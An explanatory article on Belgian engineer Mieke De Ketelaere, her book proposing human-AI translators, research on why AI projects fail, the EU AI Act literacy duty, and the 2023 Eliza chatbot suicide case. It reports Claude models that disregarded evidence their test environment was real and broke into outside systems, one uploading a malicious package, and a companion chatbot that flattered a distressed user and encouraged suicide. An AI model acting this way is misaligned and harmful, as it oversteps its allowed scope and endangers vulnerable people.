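# Mieke De Ketelaere on AI risks and the need for human-AI translators

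## De Ketelaere's career and the account of AI in "Mens versus machine"

Geertrui Mieke De Ketelaere is a Belgian engineer, author and teacher who has worked with artificial intelligence (AI) since the early 1990s. She is an adjunct professor at Vlerick Business School, advises companies on AI and speaks about it on radio, on television and at conferences. Her first book, *Mens versus machine* ("Human versus machine"), came out in 2020 and appeared in English a year later as *Wanted: Human-AI Translators*. In it she argues that AI most often fails where engineers, managers, lawmakers and citizens do not understand one another, and that society needs "AI translators", generalists who explain the technology to each of these groups. The argument relies on a description of what AI is and what it cannot do, which she wrote two years before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Her judgments about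 the limits of AI have become outdated much faster than her explanations of it.

### From Stuttgart to Vlerick

In *My story*, an autobiographical page on her website, De Ketelaere describes learning to program on a Texas Instruments home computer with 48 kilobytes of memory, a present from her parents. She studied electro-mechanical engineering in Belgium, admired the robotics industry during an exchange in Germany, and took a second degree, in technical cybernetics, at the University of Stuttgart. Her thesis used neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn from examples, to predict energy consumption. In *Wanted*, De Ketelaere (2021) recalls that training a network of eight layers and thirty variables took three days, long enough to drive to Lake Garda in Italy, go windsurfing and come back.

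In an episode of the podcast Pondering AI, recorded after she won an award in 2024, De Ketelaere said she chose AI in 1992 because the field promised to take uncertainty out of people's lives. In her view, it did so for a long time by forecasting illness, energy demand and fraud. She now thinks AI adds more uncertainty than it removes, and says this is why she moved from engineering to advocacy.

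After Stuttgart, De Ketelaere began a doctorate in AI at the University of Auckland but dropped it because, she says, her academic beliefs and the medical world did not match. She then had a long commercial career. Her Vlerick Business School faculty page, *Mieke De Ketelaere*, lists IBM, Microsoft, SAP and SAS among her employers; she spent ten years at SAS, which makes data analysis software. In 2019 she became director of the AI programme at imec, a Belgian research institute for nanotechnology and digital technology. *Geertrui Mieke de Ketelaere*, a profile on The Org, a site that collects company organisation charts, dates her post at Vlerick to December 2021. Her subject there is sustainable, ethical and trustworthy AI.

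The Belgian federal government chose De Ketelaere as an AI expert in 2019, according to Vlerick Business School. Mathieu Michel, then state secretary for digitalisation, later named her a "Digital Mind", one of a group of advisers on digital policy. She dates this appointment to 2020 on her website, but the speakers in *Mens versus machine*, a 2022 podcast by the Flemish innovation and enterprise agency VLAIO, date it to 2021. The group first met in June 2021, so the later date seems more likely. In 2024 she won the IT Person of the Year award from the Belgian trade magazine Computable, which stressed her work on the non-technical side of AI and on preparing companies for new legislation. She also earns money from keynotes and advisory posts, so she has a commercial interest in the demand for people who explain AI.

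### One book, several titles

According to Célina Buyle, a business adviser at VLAIO, in the agency's podcast, De Ketelaere first proposed a book on how plants communicate through scent. The publisher told her that nobody knew her as a writer and that she should start with her own field. She hesitated because shops already had plenty of books on AI, but she found that few of them made it understandable to a mixed audience. She wrote most of "Mens versus machine" during the lockdown of 2020, and included plants in its last chapter, "From brain to plant".

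The Dutch edition came out in November 2020. Digital Wallonia's *Mieke De Ketelaere presents her new book ‘Human versus Machine’* (2020) announced an online presentation for 11 December of that year. *Wanted: Human-AI Translators* is the English translation of the same book, despite the different title. De Ketelaere counts three translations of the Dutch text, into French, English and German. The print file of the English edition is named "MvM_engels" (the initials of the Dutch title, then the Dutch word for English) and dated 8 April 2021. The publisher's description in Pelckmans' *Wanted* (2021), the page for the English e-book of June 2021, matches the Dutch one in online Bibliotheek's *Mens versus machine* almost sentence for sentence. The chapters also match, as far as they can be compared, since Buyle and her host discuss the Dutch edition in the order of the English contents list,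 from algorithms to data to hardware, then people and ethics.

The change of title affects what a buyer expects. The Dutch title suggests a contest, though Buyle remarked that the text is really about humans *and* machines. The English title is a call for translators instead.

### How the book explains AI

De Ketelaere starts with the term "artificial intelligence". She writes that there is little argument about "artificial", but philosophers still cannot agree on what "intelligence" is, and psychologists divide it into many parts, including analytical, practical, social and emotional intelligence. She settles for a working definition of AI: "Computer systems that learn, make decisions and carry them out independently." Learning distinguishes AI from ordinary software, in which a programmer spells out every step. Carrying out decisions connects the system's calculations to the world, as when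 a program recognises a type of cucumber and makes a robot arm remove it.

This definition is handy but slightly narrow. It excludes the early rule-based programs that the same chapter counts as AI, because those did not learn. Read strictly, it also excludes a program that recommends a treatment and leaves the decision to a doctor. De Bie (2025), a computer scientist at Ghent University, gave a definition that is looser on both points in the lecture *The Future of AI*, and the European Union's AI Act uses the same wording. Under that definition, an AI system works with "varying levels of autonomy", *may* adapt after release, and can produce predictions, recommendations or content as well as decisions. "Content" is the important addition, since it covers the text and images that most people now think of first when they hear the term AI.

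De Ketelaere has since changed her own definition of AI too. In the book, the definition includes deciding and acting. On Pondering AI, she said that, strictly speaking, AI is only the algorithm that calculates a number. Engineers then wrap that number in further layers, such as guardrails and software that turns it into a decision. She compared the result to an onion and to a Russian doll. The later definition is probably better for tracing a fault, because many faults arise in the added layers.

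"Mens versus machine" begins its explanation of machine learning with the first AI programs, which followed instructions of the form "if A happens, do B". People could read the rules and see why the program did what it did. But the rules took an enormous amount of time to write, a task like telling cats from dogs in photographs was very hard to put into rules, and the program did nothing in a situation that its makers had not foreseen. With machine learning, the engineer supplies examples, and the computer adjusts its calculation until its answers fit them. It can then handle new cases, though people find it harder to see the reason for any particular answer. Neural networks are one kind of machine learning. They consist of layers of simple connected units that pass numbers to one another, and "deep learning" means learning with many such layers.

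In the European Science-Media Hub's *Demystifying artificial intelligence* (2022), an interview ahead of a lecture at the European Parliament, De Ketelaere used a handwritten 8 to show how a computer's input differs from what a person sees. A person recognises the 8 at once, but the computer receives a grid of pixels, each with a number for its shade of grey, and has to identify the 8 from those numbers.

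Such learning comes in three kinds, which Buyle summarised for VLAIO:

- In supervised learning, people label the examples: this photograph shows a cat and that one does not, this customer left the company and that one stayed.
- In unsupervised learning, the computer gets no labels and looks for groups by itself, such as customers who behaved alike in the past.
- In reinforcement learning, it tries things out and receives rewards and penalties. Buyle's comparison is with someone learning to walk through a doorway, who hits the wall when wrong and can walk on when right.

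The book's best example is a case of supervised learning. Makoto Koike, a Japanese systems engineer from the car industry, began helping on his parents' cucumber farm in 2016. During the harvest his mother spent at least eight hours a day sorting cucumbers into nine classes by shape, size and colour, a skill the family thought too difficult to teach to part-time workers. Koike trained a neural network on photographs of cucumbers until it had learned his mother's way of sorting, then built a sorting machine around it.

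De Ketelaere divides such work into a cycle of four steps, which people go through thousands of times a day without noticing. A system *processes* its input into a usable form, *understands* it by finding patterns, *reasons* from the patterns to a decision, and *acts*. In Koike's machine, the steps would be turning the picture into numbers, matching them with what the network had learned, choosing one of nine classes, and moving the cucumber to its place. Most people would hardly call picking the most likely class reasoning, and De Ketelaere says elsewhere in the chapter that systems of this type cannot reason.

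To run the cycle, a system needs three building blocks: algorithms (the mathematical procedures by which it learns), data, and hardware to store the data and do the calculations. Koike used free algorithms from Google, his photographs as data, and hardware that included a Raspberry Pi, a small computer for hobby projects. A fault in one block spoils the rest. Buyle retells a case from the book in which Amazon experimented with a program to judge job applications and trained it on the CVs of people it had hired. Those hired for programming jobs were mostly men, and the program gave women lower scores.

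Finally, "Mens versus machine" describes three levels of AI. Narrow AI does specific tasks in a specific context, often better than people do, but is mostly useless outside it. Koike's cucumber sorter, for example, cannot filter spam and might even fail on European cucumbers, which look different. Broad AI could apply knowledge from one field to another and work smoothly with people and other systems. Super AI would be far more intelligent than humans.

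De Ketelaere uses the example of a lion to show the difference between the first two levels. A tourist who meets a lion on safari in South Africa will want to leave, but feels no need to run from one behind bars in a zoo. She writes that a program can learn to recognise lions in pictures very well, but that it is very difficult to give it the general understanding needed to tell which lion is dangerous.

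### What AI was not supposed to do

The explanatory parts of "Mens versus machine" are still useful. The large language models behind today's chatbots are deep neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they run on the same three building blocks. Only the list of three kinds of learning needs an addition. A language model learns mostly from text that nobody has labelled, because the next word in the text is itself the right answer. This does not fit the first or second kind of learning very well.

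The ladder of AI levels has held up less well. In 2021 De Ketelaere placed the vast majority of systems on the narrow level and thought broad AI "a long way" off. By November 2024 Vincent Ginis, a Brussels AI researcher, was calling it outdated to think that AI can only do simple, repetitive work. In SKEPP's *Misvattingen over artificiële intelligentie*, a set of expert answers collected by a Flemish sceptics' society, he described language models as general-purpose tools that summarise documents, analyse data, produce mathematical reasoning and even steer robots. In the book, De Ketelaere recounts that AI was meant to take over dangerous, dull and dirty tasks first, with difficult ones as a later ambition. Ginis, however, finds language models harder to use for the dull tasks because they sometimes make things up, and he would not let one copy his students' marks into the university's software.

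De Ketelaere was firmer about AI's limits in her 2022 interview with the European Science-Media Hub, published three weeks before ChatGPT was released. She said that a vision system fails to recognise a snowman shown upside down, which any child could do, because it has not learned the abstract concept of a snowman. She also listed creativity, consciousness, common sense, emotions, abstraction, generalisation and causal reasoning as things humans do better.

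The snowman example is a fair observation about one system, but engineers can correct that failure by adding rotated pictures to the training data. The broader claim, that AI does not abstract, needs a broader test. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), published in March 2026, presents a set of reasoning puzzles that humans could solve in full and on which the leading AI models scored under 1%. That result strongly supported De Ketelaere's claim. In November, however, OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to the ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The difference between those scores shows how much the layers around a model still matter, which fits her onion metaphor. But a score of 70% on such puzzles can no longer be explained by saying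 that AI has no grasp of abstraction.

The same is true of creativity, at least in mathematics. In December 2025 Bennie Mols, the journalist who had interviewed De Ketelaere in 2022, reported a computer scientist's view that mathematics would probably be the first field to show signs of superintelligence. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes AI-generated methods, published by OpenAI in October 2026, for multiplying whole numbers in slightly fewer steps than most experts had believed possible. Such results don't settle whether AI can have consciousness or emotions, and De Ketelaere may well be right about both.

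Her position on superintelligence has hardened while the evidence moved the other way. "Mens versus machine" called it science fiction "for the time being" and left open whether any system would ever surpass human intelligence. That careful claim needs little correction even now, since a system can be ahead of people in some fields without being far more intelligent in all of them. But on Pondering AI she said that matching human intelligence was already known to be "impossible", because nobody can define intelligence and nobody fully understands the brain. Neither reason is very convincing. Engineers built systems that write text and prove theorems without first defining intelligence. And if intelligence can't be defined, it is hard to see how anyone could know that matching it is impossible.

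She also objects to spending so much money on copying what people can already do, and this objection holds however well AI scores on tests. In the same episode, she said that a hundred birds fly together without colliding, while four drones in her laboratory crash into each other, and that dogs can smell illness. She would like research to turn to forms of intelligence that humans lack, which returns to the theme of the plant book.

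In 2022 De Ketelaere called stories in which robots take over the world ineffective and "so far away from reality", and attributed the fear of robots to human arrogance about being the superior species. Other experts in Belgium are divided. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, answering the same question as Ginis for SKEPP, called the takeover a myth that hides the people still in control, and pointed out that intelligence does not by itself bring power. Ginis takes the prospect of self-improving AI more seriously. In VUB's *Interview VRT NWS Laat about Anthropic’s warning for recursive self-improvement*, a summary of a television appearance, he describes it as a new threshold in AI safety.

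*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases from 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models found evidence that their surroundings were real, gave it too little weight and carried on. One of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

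This closely resembles the example of the lion in the zoo. The models were far more skilled than anything De Ketelaere described in 2021, but they still mistook an animal in the wild for one behind bars, though people had told them the bars were there.

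## The proposal for human-AI translators

The English edition of the book opens on a weekday morning in 2019, when De Ketelaere was running the AI programme at imec. She and some colleagues met the managers of a Belgian energy supplier and spent an hour discussing automatic systems that could use customer data and smart meters to build a more personal relationship with customers. One of the managers then suggested that "maybe we should do something about AI as well", although they had been talking about AI the whole time without using the term.

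Back at the office, a member of De Ketelaere's team showed her a new method that improved an AI system's accuracy, at least in theory. She was pleased, but then wondered whether industry needed the improvement, whether it was worth the extra cost, how to explain it to outsiders, and what would happen if someone misused it. That evening a relative, frightened by a debate about AI, phoned to ask whether robots would take people's jobs and who is responsible when a self-driving car crashes. De Ketelaere tried to answer all her questions, but the relative was still afraid.

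De Ketelaere bases her argument on this day. Managers who will answer for AI systems do not know how the systems work, and engineers look at them too narrowly and often ignore the social consequences. She writes that implementation therefore "most often fails" when the technology is put to use in the real world. She accepts that hard technical problems remain, but she rejects the view, which she finds common among AI researchers, that technical rules alone can prevent harm, because engineers cannot foresee every situation. For the same reason, she would not blame engineers alone when something goes wrong.

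"Most often" is a claim about how many projects fail and why. The day in 2019 can't support it, because no project failed that day. The story also reflects as badly on the engineers as on the managers, because the engineers talked for an hour without checking whether anyone was following.

### What the translator does

De Ketelaere reissued the opening chapter as a free e-book, *A Manual for AI Translators* (2021). Its diagram of the role links the translator to six groups: sociologists, citizens, businesses, technologists, policymakers and governments. Lawyers are missing from the diagram but not from the text, which gives the translator these tasks:

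- explain to managers what engineers need and ask for
- bring citizens' concerns to the engineers
- explain technical systems to legal experts, so that they can write fitting rules
- judge whether an algorithm could do harm once it is online
- tell a management team when AI is not the best solution for its needs.

The last two tasks require judgment as well as explanation. In her 2022 interview with the European Science-Media Hub, De Ketelaere said that people should adopt AI only where it has clear added value, and that translators should connect "people, planet and profit". By that standard, a translator should advise against AI where a simpler tool would do, or where the loss of privacy or the energy use outweighs the benefit. In her book, for instance, she asks whether an electric toothbrush needs AI to show its owner where to brush more.

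She wants generalists in this role because she sees too many specialists who know a lot about one aspect of AI and too few people who understand the whole. Célina Buyle, the business adviser from VLAIO's podcast, recognised the role as "exactly" what commercial engineers train for. Buyle studied commercial engineering at Ghent University and was one of eight students out of two hundred who chose a master's that amounted to data science from a business angle. Such students sample every specialism and learn to talk with all the experts without being able to do each expert's job. Universities were therefore already training a small number of people like this before De Ketelaere named the role. Buyle adds checking the data to the translator's tasks, since this takes someone who knows both how algorithms work and what the data mean to the business.

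### A constructed example

The company and figures below are invented, but the problem is close to De Ketelaere's old job as head of customer intelligence at SAS. She says in MultiMinds' *Eureka! with Mieke De Ketelaere* (2021) that she spent her days there predicting customers' behaviour and her evenings on stage preaching moral values for the handling of personal data.

Suppose an energy supplier has 10,000 customers, 500 of whom are about to leave. Its managers ask for an AI system to "reduce customer losses", which is not yet specific enough for an engineer to build. *From Business Problems to AI Solutions* (Trabelsi, Benzarti and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same request can lead to a system that predicts who will leave, predicts when they will leave, sorts customers into groups, or recommends how to keep them. Each needs different data. The translator and the managers choose the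 first, and the engineers build a model that flags 800 customers, 400 of whom really are about to leave.

| | About to leave | Staying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,100 | 9,200 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The engineers correctly report an accuracy of 95%, because the model is right about 400 + 9,100 = 9,500 customers. But a model that flags nobody would also be 95% accurate, because it would be right about the 9,500 customers who stay.

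The manager therefore needs other numbers. The model finds 400 of the 500 leavers, or 80%, and half of its 800 warnings are right. A random sample of 800 customers would include about 40 leavers, so the model does ten times better than chance. Whether that is worth paying for depends on what the company does next. If a call costs €10 and persuades one leaver in four to stay, 800 calls cost €8,000 and keep 100 customers, at €80 each. If a customer is worth less than that, the manager should drop the plan. The question De Ketelaere asked herself about her team's result can be answered the same way. A new version might flag only 200 customers, 150 of them leavers. Its accuracy would rise to 96%, but it would miss 350 leavers instead of 100.

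The *lawyer* cares less about these percentages than about what happens to people. The translator says that the system profiles named customers, and explains which data it uses (smart-meter readings can show when somebody is at home) and whether an employee or the software decides what to do with a flag. A friendly phone call would do little harm to the 400 flagged customers who had no plan to leave, but a worse contract would harm them.

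The translator tells the *customer* that the company compares customers' behaviour with that of people who left before, and that a flag is a guess and is wrong half the time. If customers dislike the use of their meter readings, the translator tells the engineers, who can train the model without the readings and report how many more leavers it misses. The manager then has to weigh lost customers against privacy.

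### The analytics translator

Business consultants had promoted a similar role a few years earlier. In *Analytics translator* (2018), the McKinsey consultants Henke, Levine and McInerney described a person who works between a company's data scientists and its managers. Analytics translators help choose the problem and find the data. They make sure that the model solves the problem in a form the business can interpret, turn its results into recommendations, and get the staff to use them. They do not have to build models, but they should be able to spot errors in them. The consultants considered knowledge of the industry and the company most important, so they advised companies to train their own employees rather than hire. In McKinsey's *The new analytics translator*, a partner at the firm who had trained as an economist went further and said that a computing background "can go against you".

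The two roles overlap most at the start of a project and least at the end. An analytics translator works for one company to raise the return on its investment. The last of the five steps is to drive adoption. De Ketelaere's translator also speaks for citizens, who may not want the system at all. In the example above, the analytics translator has succeeded once the staff make the 800 calls, while De Ketelaere's translator still has to find out what customers think of the calls.

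McKinsey's research institute forecast that the United States would need two to four million translators by 2026. Although that year has come, the forecast is almost impossible to check. Fortune (2019) reported that such people worked under so many job titles that nobody knew how many there were. The insurer MassMutual estimated that its product managers, who did this work, had added "tens of millions of dollars" to revenues and profits. Data Science Central's sceptical article *Analytics Translators* noted that data scientists were adopting the title on LinkedIn although no one knew what it meant. Translators in De Ketelaere's broader sense are even harder to count.

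### Why AI projects fail

The best-known evidence for her diagnosis comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail*, the most important cause they gave was that the people involved had different goals. The failure rate in the headline deserves less trust, because 65 interviews cannot establish such a rate. Engineers may also notice their managers' faults more readily than their own. *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (2026) lists all five of RAND's root causes: failures of leadership, poor data, engineers chasing new technology, too little investment in infrastructure for deploying models, and problems that AI cannot yet solve. A translator could help a lot with the first and third, somewhat with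 the second, and little with the other two beyond warning about them.

Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software*, analysed 73 videos (66 hours) of talks by practitioners, most of them in leading positions. They found 17 recurring problems, often rooted in organisation or management. Because they set out to find this kind of problem, their study can't show how common it is compared with technical trouble. The recordings end in May 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Still, products built because of hype came up in almost half of the videos, which supports De Ketelaere's wish for someone who can advise against AI. Much of the friction was between data scientists, who build a model, and software engineers, who have to make it work in a product. Her diagram puts both in one group, "technologists". Between these two groups, an extra person may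 not be the answer, because the talks describe teams that met over every detail of every new version because they lacked documentation and clear procedures.

Later sources mostly agree that poor understanding does damage, though their evidence is thin. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025), an interview study of AI projects for social good, reports that researchers and their partner organisations lost time to jargon and to fears about a different kind of AI from the one being offered. *AI and Agile Software Development* (2025) summarises a software workshop where one group named "missing AI literacy" as the main reason AI brought teams no value. *AI Application Operations* (2026) draws on its authors' own projects and blames a gap between the competence organisations think they have and what they actually have. All three rely on what people involved in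 such projects believe went wrong.

The most direct support comes from Trabelsi and colleagues, who reviewed 18 published methods for planning AI systems. Most of the methods list the choice of a machine-learning task among their results, but only four give even partial guidance on getting from the business problem to that task. None does so systematically, so practitioners rely on intuition. De Ketelaere describes the same gap, but the reviewers want to close it with written rules. Under such rules, a question like "which category does this belong to?" would indicate one type of system, and a lack of labelled examples would rule out another. If the rules work, a checklist could do part of the translator's job.

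There is less evidence that a go-between makes projects succeed. Three Stanford researchers spent four years with a fashion company's software developers, and Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* (2025) reports on two projects by the same team. The successful one helped about ten specialists distribute products among shops. They had one boss, did the same work and saw it as central to their jobs. The failed one was meant to improve the ratio of sales to staff costs in shops. It involved nearly 200 store managers who answered to different superiors, ran very different shops and often thought the question marginal. The researchers suggest that companies consider creating a go-between to carry information between experts and developers. But they compared two kinds of task, so their study doesn't test whether a go-between would have saved the second project.

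### The AI Act's literacy duty

European law has adopted part of De Ketelaere's aim in a weaker form. Article 4 of the AI Act originally required organisations that develop or use AI systems to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The amended wording, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires them to "take measures to support the development" of that literacy, but not to guarantee any particular level for any individual. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

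The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the change because, according to its recitals, a strict duty did not suit every type of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) nevertheless welcomed the result because lawmakers had kept the article.

The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Five takeaways from the EU Commission's AI literacy Q&As* reports that the Commission had said regulators would enforce the literacy duty only from 3 August 2026. Regulators therefore never enforced the stricter version.

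Even the old wording covered only part of what De Ketelaere wants. The Act's definition of AI literacy includes "affected persons", but the duty in Article 4 covers only staff and others who work with AI on an organisation's behalf. The energy supplier in the example would have to train its call centre, but Article 4 would not require it to explain the flags to its customers. The article also does not mention intermediaries. It relies on training to spread knowledge, which fits De Ketelaere's other demand, in her interview with MultiMinds, that everybody should get at least some idea of what AI is about.

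### Power, chatbots and technical limits

A translator can explain an AI system perfectly and still have no say in what happens to it. Stanford HAI points out that AI developers have no formal authority over other departments, and a translator would have none either unless managers granted it. The Institute for Accountability in the Digital Age, introducing a 2023 conversation with De Ketelaere of Vlerick Business School, asked how people who each bring their own "interests, values and semantics" to the table can understand each other. A translator can deal with the semantics, but understanding does not settle conflicts of interest. If the supplier's manager knows what customers think of the meter readings and uses them anyway, more translation will not help. The book proposes a wider debate that includes as many disciplines as possible. This makes it harder for managers to plead ignorance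 but does not give the translator the power to block their decisions.

*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, a 31-month observational study of the Dutch police, followed intelligence officers who were assigned to translate an algorithm's crime predictions for police management. They began as messengers, became interpreters, and ended as curators who replaced the predictions with their own judgments. Nobody could see how the algorithm had reached its results, so the officers could not explain them. This is probably the most serious warning for De Ketelaere's proposal, because the people who need a translator are the least able to check the translation. Her requirement that translators understand the technology helps only where someone can understand it. A simple safeguard would be to keep the system's original output next to the translator's version and compare both with what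 happened.

Chatbots, which De Ketelaere could not have counted on in 2021, now do much of the explaining. A chatbot could have answered most of her relative's questions, or told the energy managers what they had been listening to. It can also work out the table of customers above and describe it separately for a manager, a lawyer and a customer. But the energy managers did not know there was anything to ask. In the MultiMinds interview, De Ketelaere describes a face-recognition model used in Asia that had been trained on Western faces because the business had not told the data scientist where it would run. A chatbot can ask about that too, but somebody in the company has to know the answer and pass it on. Someone also has to notice when the chatbot is wrong. The workshop group in *AI and Agile Software Development* also blamed missing AI literacy when teams could not deal with false statements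 from AI. The translator's work is likely to shift from explaining towards negotiating and checking.

Some projects would fail even if everyone involved understood them. The 200 shops in the Stanford study differed so much that a single tool could hardly have served them all. *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* reports that companies with AI experience had more trouble with technical fit than newcomers did, perhaps because they attempt harder things. De Ketelaere would reply that a translator should spot such cases early and either advise against them or shrink them, as the Stanford researchers suggested doing by starting with the ten or twenty worst-performing shops. To give good advice, the translator has to know what AI can do, and one who still relied on the 2021 book for this would turn down projects that now work.

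## The Eliza chatbot case and the 2023 open letter

In early 2023 a bereaved Belgian family asked De Ketelaere to help them understand what a chatbot had written to a family member. She became the link between the family, the press and the government, a role much like that of the AI translator in her book. Much of her public work since then has been about companion chatbots, which are programs with made-up personalities that companies offer as friends, partners or confidants.

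### Six weeks of conversation

La Libre published the fullest account, *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), on 28 March. To protect two young children, the newspaper calls the man Pierre and his widow Claire. Pierre was a health researcher in his thirties. About two years before his death, he put his doctorate aside, disappointed with his results, and began to read obsessively about climate change. He withdrew from his family, became very religious, and came to believe that only technology and AI could avert disaster. During a crisis long before he discovered the chatbot, Claire had urged him to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit or treat him.

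Pierre began talking to "Eliza", a chatbot on the Chai app, six weeks before he died by suicide. The app used GPT-J, a free language model from the research group EleutherAI. Claire paid little attention at first, then noticed him typing more and more. The family read the conversations only after his death. According to La Libre, Eliza almost always went along with his reasoning, never contradicted him, and wrote as if it were a rival to his wife. Pierre raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would save humanity through AI. Belga's *We will live as one in heaven* reports that the chatbot did not try to dissuade him when he shared suicidal thoughts. Claire is convinced that he would still be alive without the chatbot, and the psychiatrist he occasionally saw agreed.

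Claire's father then saw De Ketelaere on *Terzake*, a current-affairs programme of the Flemish public broadcaster VRT, where she discussed ChatGPT and said that people should be able to demand more accountability and transparency from the technology giants. He wrote to her about his son-in-law. She met the family, put them in touch with La Libre and sat in on the two-hour interview. Mathieu Michel, the state secretary who had made her one of his advisers, also spoke with the family and called the death "a grave precedent". The Brussels Times adds that Michel had a working group preparing changes to the draft of the EU AI Act.

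### De Ketelaere's reading of the messages

La Libre also interviewed De Ketelaere, in *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal* (Lovens, 2023). She said that the first exchanges looked ordinary, but that she grew suspicious when Eliza began to use phrases such as "Oh, God no…" and "Work sucks", and concluded that somebody was amusing themselves with Pierre through the chatbot. She then partly took this back, because she had learned from the developers' online discussions that they could not type replies live, although they could load pieces of human conversation into a bot beforehand.

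*Complaint against Chai Research Corp* (Dewitte and De Ketelaere, 2023) explains how bots on the Chai app work. De Ketelaere and Pierre Dewitte, a researcher at KU Leuven, filed this privacy complaint on 15 April. Anyone who makes a bot on Chai can fill in a welcome message, a "memory" that describes the bot's character and its attitude to the user, and a "prompt", which may be a sample conversation. When a user writes to the bot, the app appears to send all these texts to the language model together with the new message and earlier parts of the conversation. The model then continues the text. If someone describes a bot as warm and rather jealous and adds a sample conversation full of exclamations, the model will continue in that style without a person writing the replies.

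De Ketelaere was right that people could give these bots a personality with a few keywords and feed them human dialogue, but the phrases she noticed do not prove that anyone had done so with Eliza. The Markup's *In AI We (Don't) Trust* (2023) explains that chatbots imitate the way people write online, and GPT-J's training text included chat logs, subtitles and office emails, all of which contain complaints about work. Chai had also changed the model. In Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023), its co-founder Thomas Rialan said that "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was the company's own work and that EleutherAI was not to blame. An exclamation could come from the training text, Chai's tuning or the bot's maker, and readers can't tell which from the message alone. It is also unclear who made the bot, because Eliza was the app's default bot and users had made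 several others with the same name.

She also said of the bot makers, "We are in the dark web," which is wrong. The dark web consists of sites that people can reach only with special software that hides who runs and visits them. Chai was in Apple's and Google's app stores and had an office in California. De Ketelaere did find anonymous developers, one of whom used the name "Pervert Bully", but that name is not evidence that the developer had anything to do with Pierre.

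The complaint contains a more ordinary explanation for Eliza's behaviour. Chai ranked its bots by user engagement and average conversation length. Dewitte's *The risks of AI companion chatbots* gives the same point as a reason for choosing Chai as a target, since the company rewarded independent developers for engagement rather than safety. A bot that agrees with everything and professes love would probably rank well, even if nobody intended harm. Chai also had a financial interest in long conversations, because it allowed 70 free messages a day and pressed users to subscribe for €14 a month. In 2022 Rialan spoke of about 100,000 daily users, mostly teenagers, and 300 million messages a month. That is about 100 messages a day per user, perhaps counting the bots' replies.

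In the interview, De Ketelaere called it "a lie" when Eliza claimed to recall earlier conversations, because a chatbot does not remember. Three weeks later, she and Dewitte corrected this in the complaint, writing that Chai's bots do remember what users have told them. Both statements are partly true. The language model stores nothing between messages, but the app can feed it earlier text. GPT-J can take in only about 1,500 English words at once, so after six weeks it could not have drawn on most of a conversation unless the app had saved parts of it separately. Eliza's claims to remember could therefore be true in some cases and invented in others. De Ketelaere also mentioned chatbots' claims to be tired or to have had a busy day, which are always false.

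Her criticism that nothing happened when suicide came up has the best support. For *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023), De Standaard made its own bot on Chai and posed as a depressed person. The bot tried to cheer the user up a few times and then encouraged suicide, and the app never suggested professional help. After De Standaard sent Rialan a screenshot, Chai added a message referring people to a helpline (in Belgium, the Suicide Line on 1813). Vice tested the app after this change and still got dangerous information by asking for it directly.

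De Ketelaere thought the chatbot should have stopped or given a warning as soon as the word "suicide" appeared. But a filter for one word would miss much of a conversation about sacrifice and paradise. Cutting people off can also be risky. Vice reported that when Replika, a rival companion app, restricted erotic role-play, some users who depended on it had mental health crises. A safer system would have to respond to what someone means and help them reach another person.

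Above all, she demanded that companies test chatbots before release, as they must test new medicines. The comparison makes a convincing case that companies should look for harm before release, but the testing method would need adapting. A medicine stays the same after approval, whereas any user could build a new Chai bot in minutes and the company could retrain the underlying model. Tests would have to cover the worst bots people can build and continue after release. Maastricht University's *Virtual companions, real responsibility* describes a 2025 proposal of this kind, with simple, freely available tools that continually check chatbots' safety.

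### Tim Verheyden's objection

Tim Verheyden, who covers technology and society for VRT, objected to how the story was made public. He wrote that VRT and the magazine *Knack* had known about the case for weeks, but neither could objectively examine the link between the chatbot and the death. Before a planned interview with the widow, VRT asked an intermediary, whom Verheyden describes as a leading AI expert contacted by the family, whether the man had had psychological problems before he found Eliza, whether he could have had a psychosis, and whether he was taking medication that affects behaviour. The intermediary rejected the questions as intrusive and sensational, and said that what mattered was preventing a repetition. VRT withdrew from the interview, though Verheyden adds that it was no longer welcome anyway.

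Verheyden does not name the intermediary, but he very probably means De Ketelaere, since La Libre says it reached the family through her. There is a good defence of the refusal, because Claire wanted to protect her children from the press and medical details about a dead man are private. But De Ketelaere was then the family's gatekeeper, the expert who explained the evidence and a campaigner for stricter rules. In her book, she asks translators to carry questions in both directions, but here she stopped some of them.

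La Libre answered some of Verheyden's questions by reporting the earlier crisis and the occasional visits to a psychiatrist, and De Standaard wrote of a history of psychological difficulties. The questions about psychosis and medication remained open. Verheyden concluded that a direct link is hard to prove from the small part of the conversations that La Libre printed, and that the excerpts show at most that the chatbot did not stop the man.

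OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, is far less careful, classifying the death as having "directly resulted" from the chatbot. A later consumer complaint used the milder "contributed to". It seems likely that the chatbot contributed, given how Eliza responded, but the published evidence cannot settle the question. The argument for safety rules does not depend on the answer, because De Standaard's test showed that the app could encourage suicide, which was dangerous regardless of Pierre's medical history.

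### The open letter of 31 March

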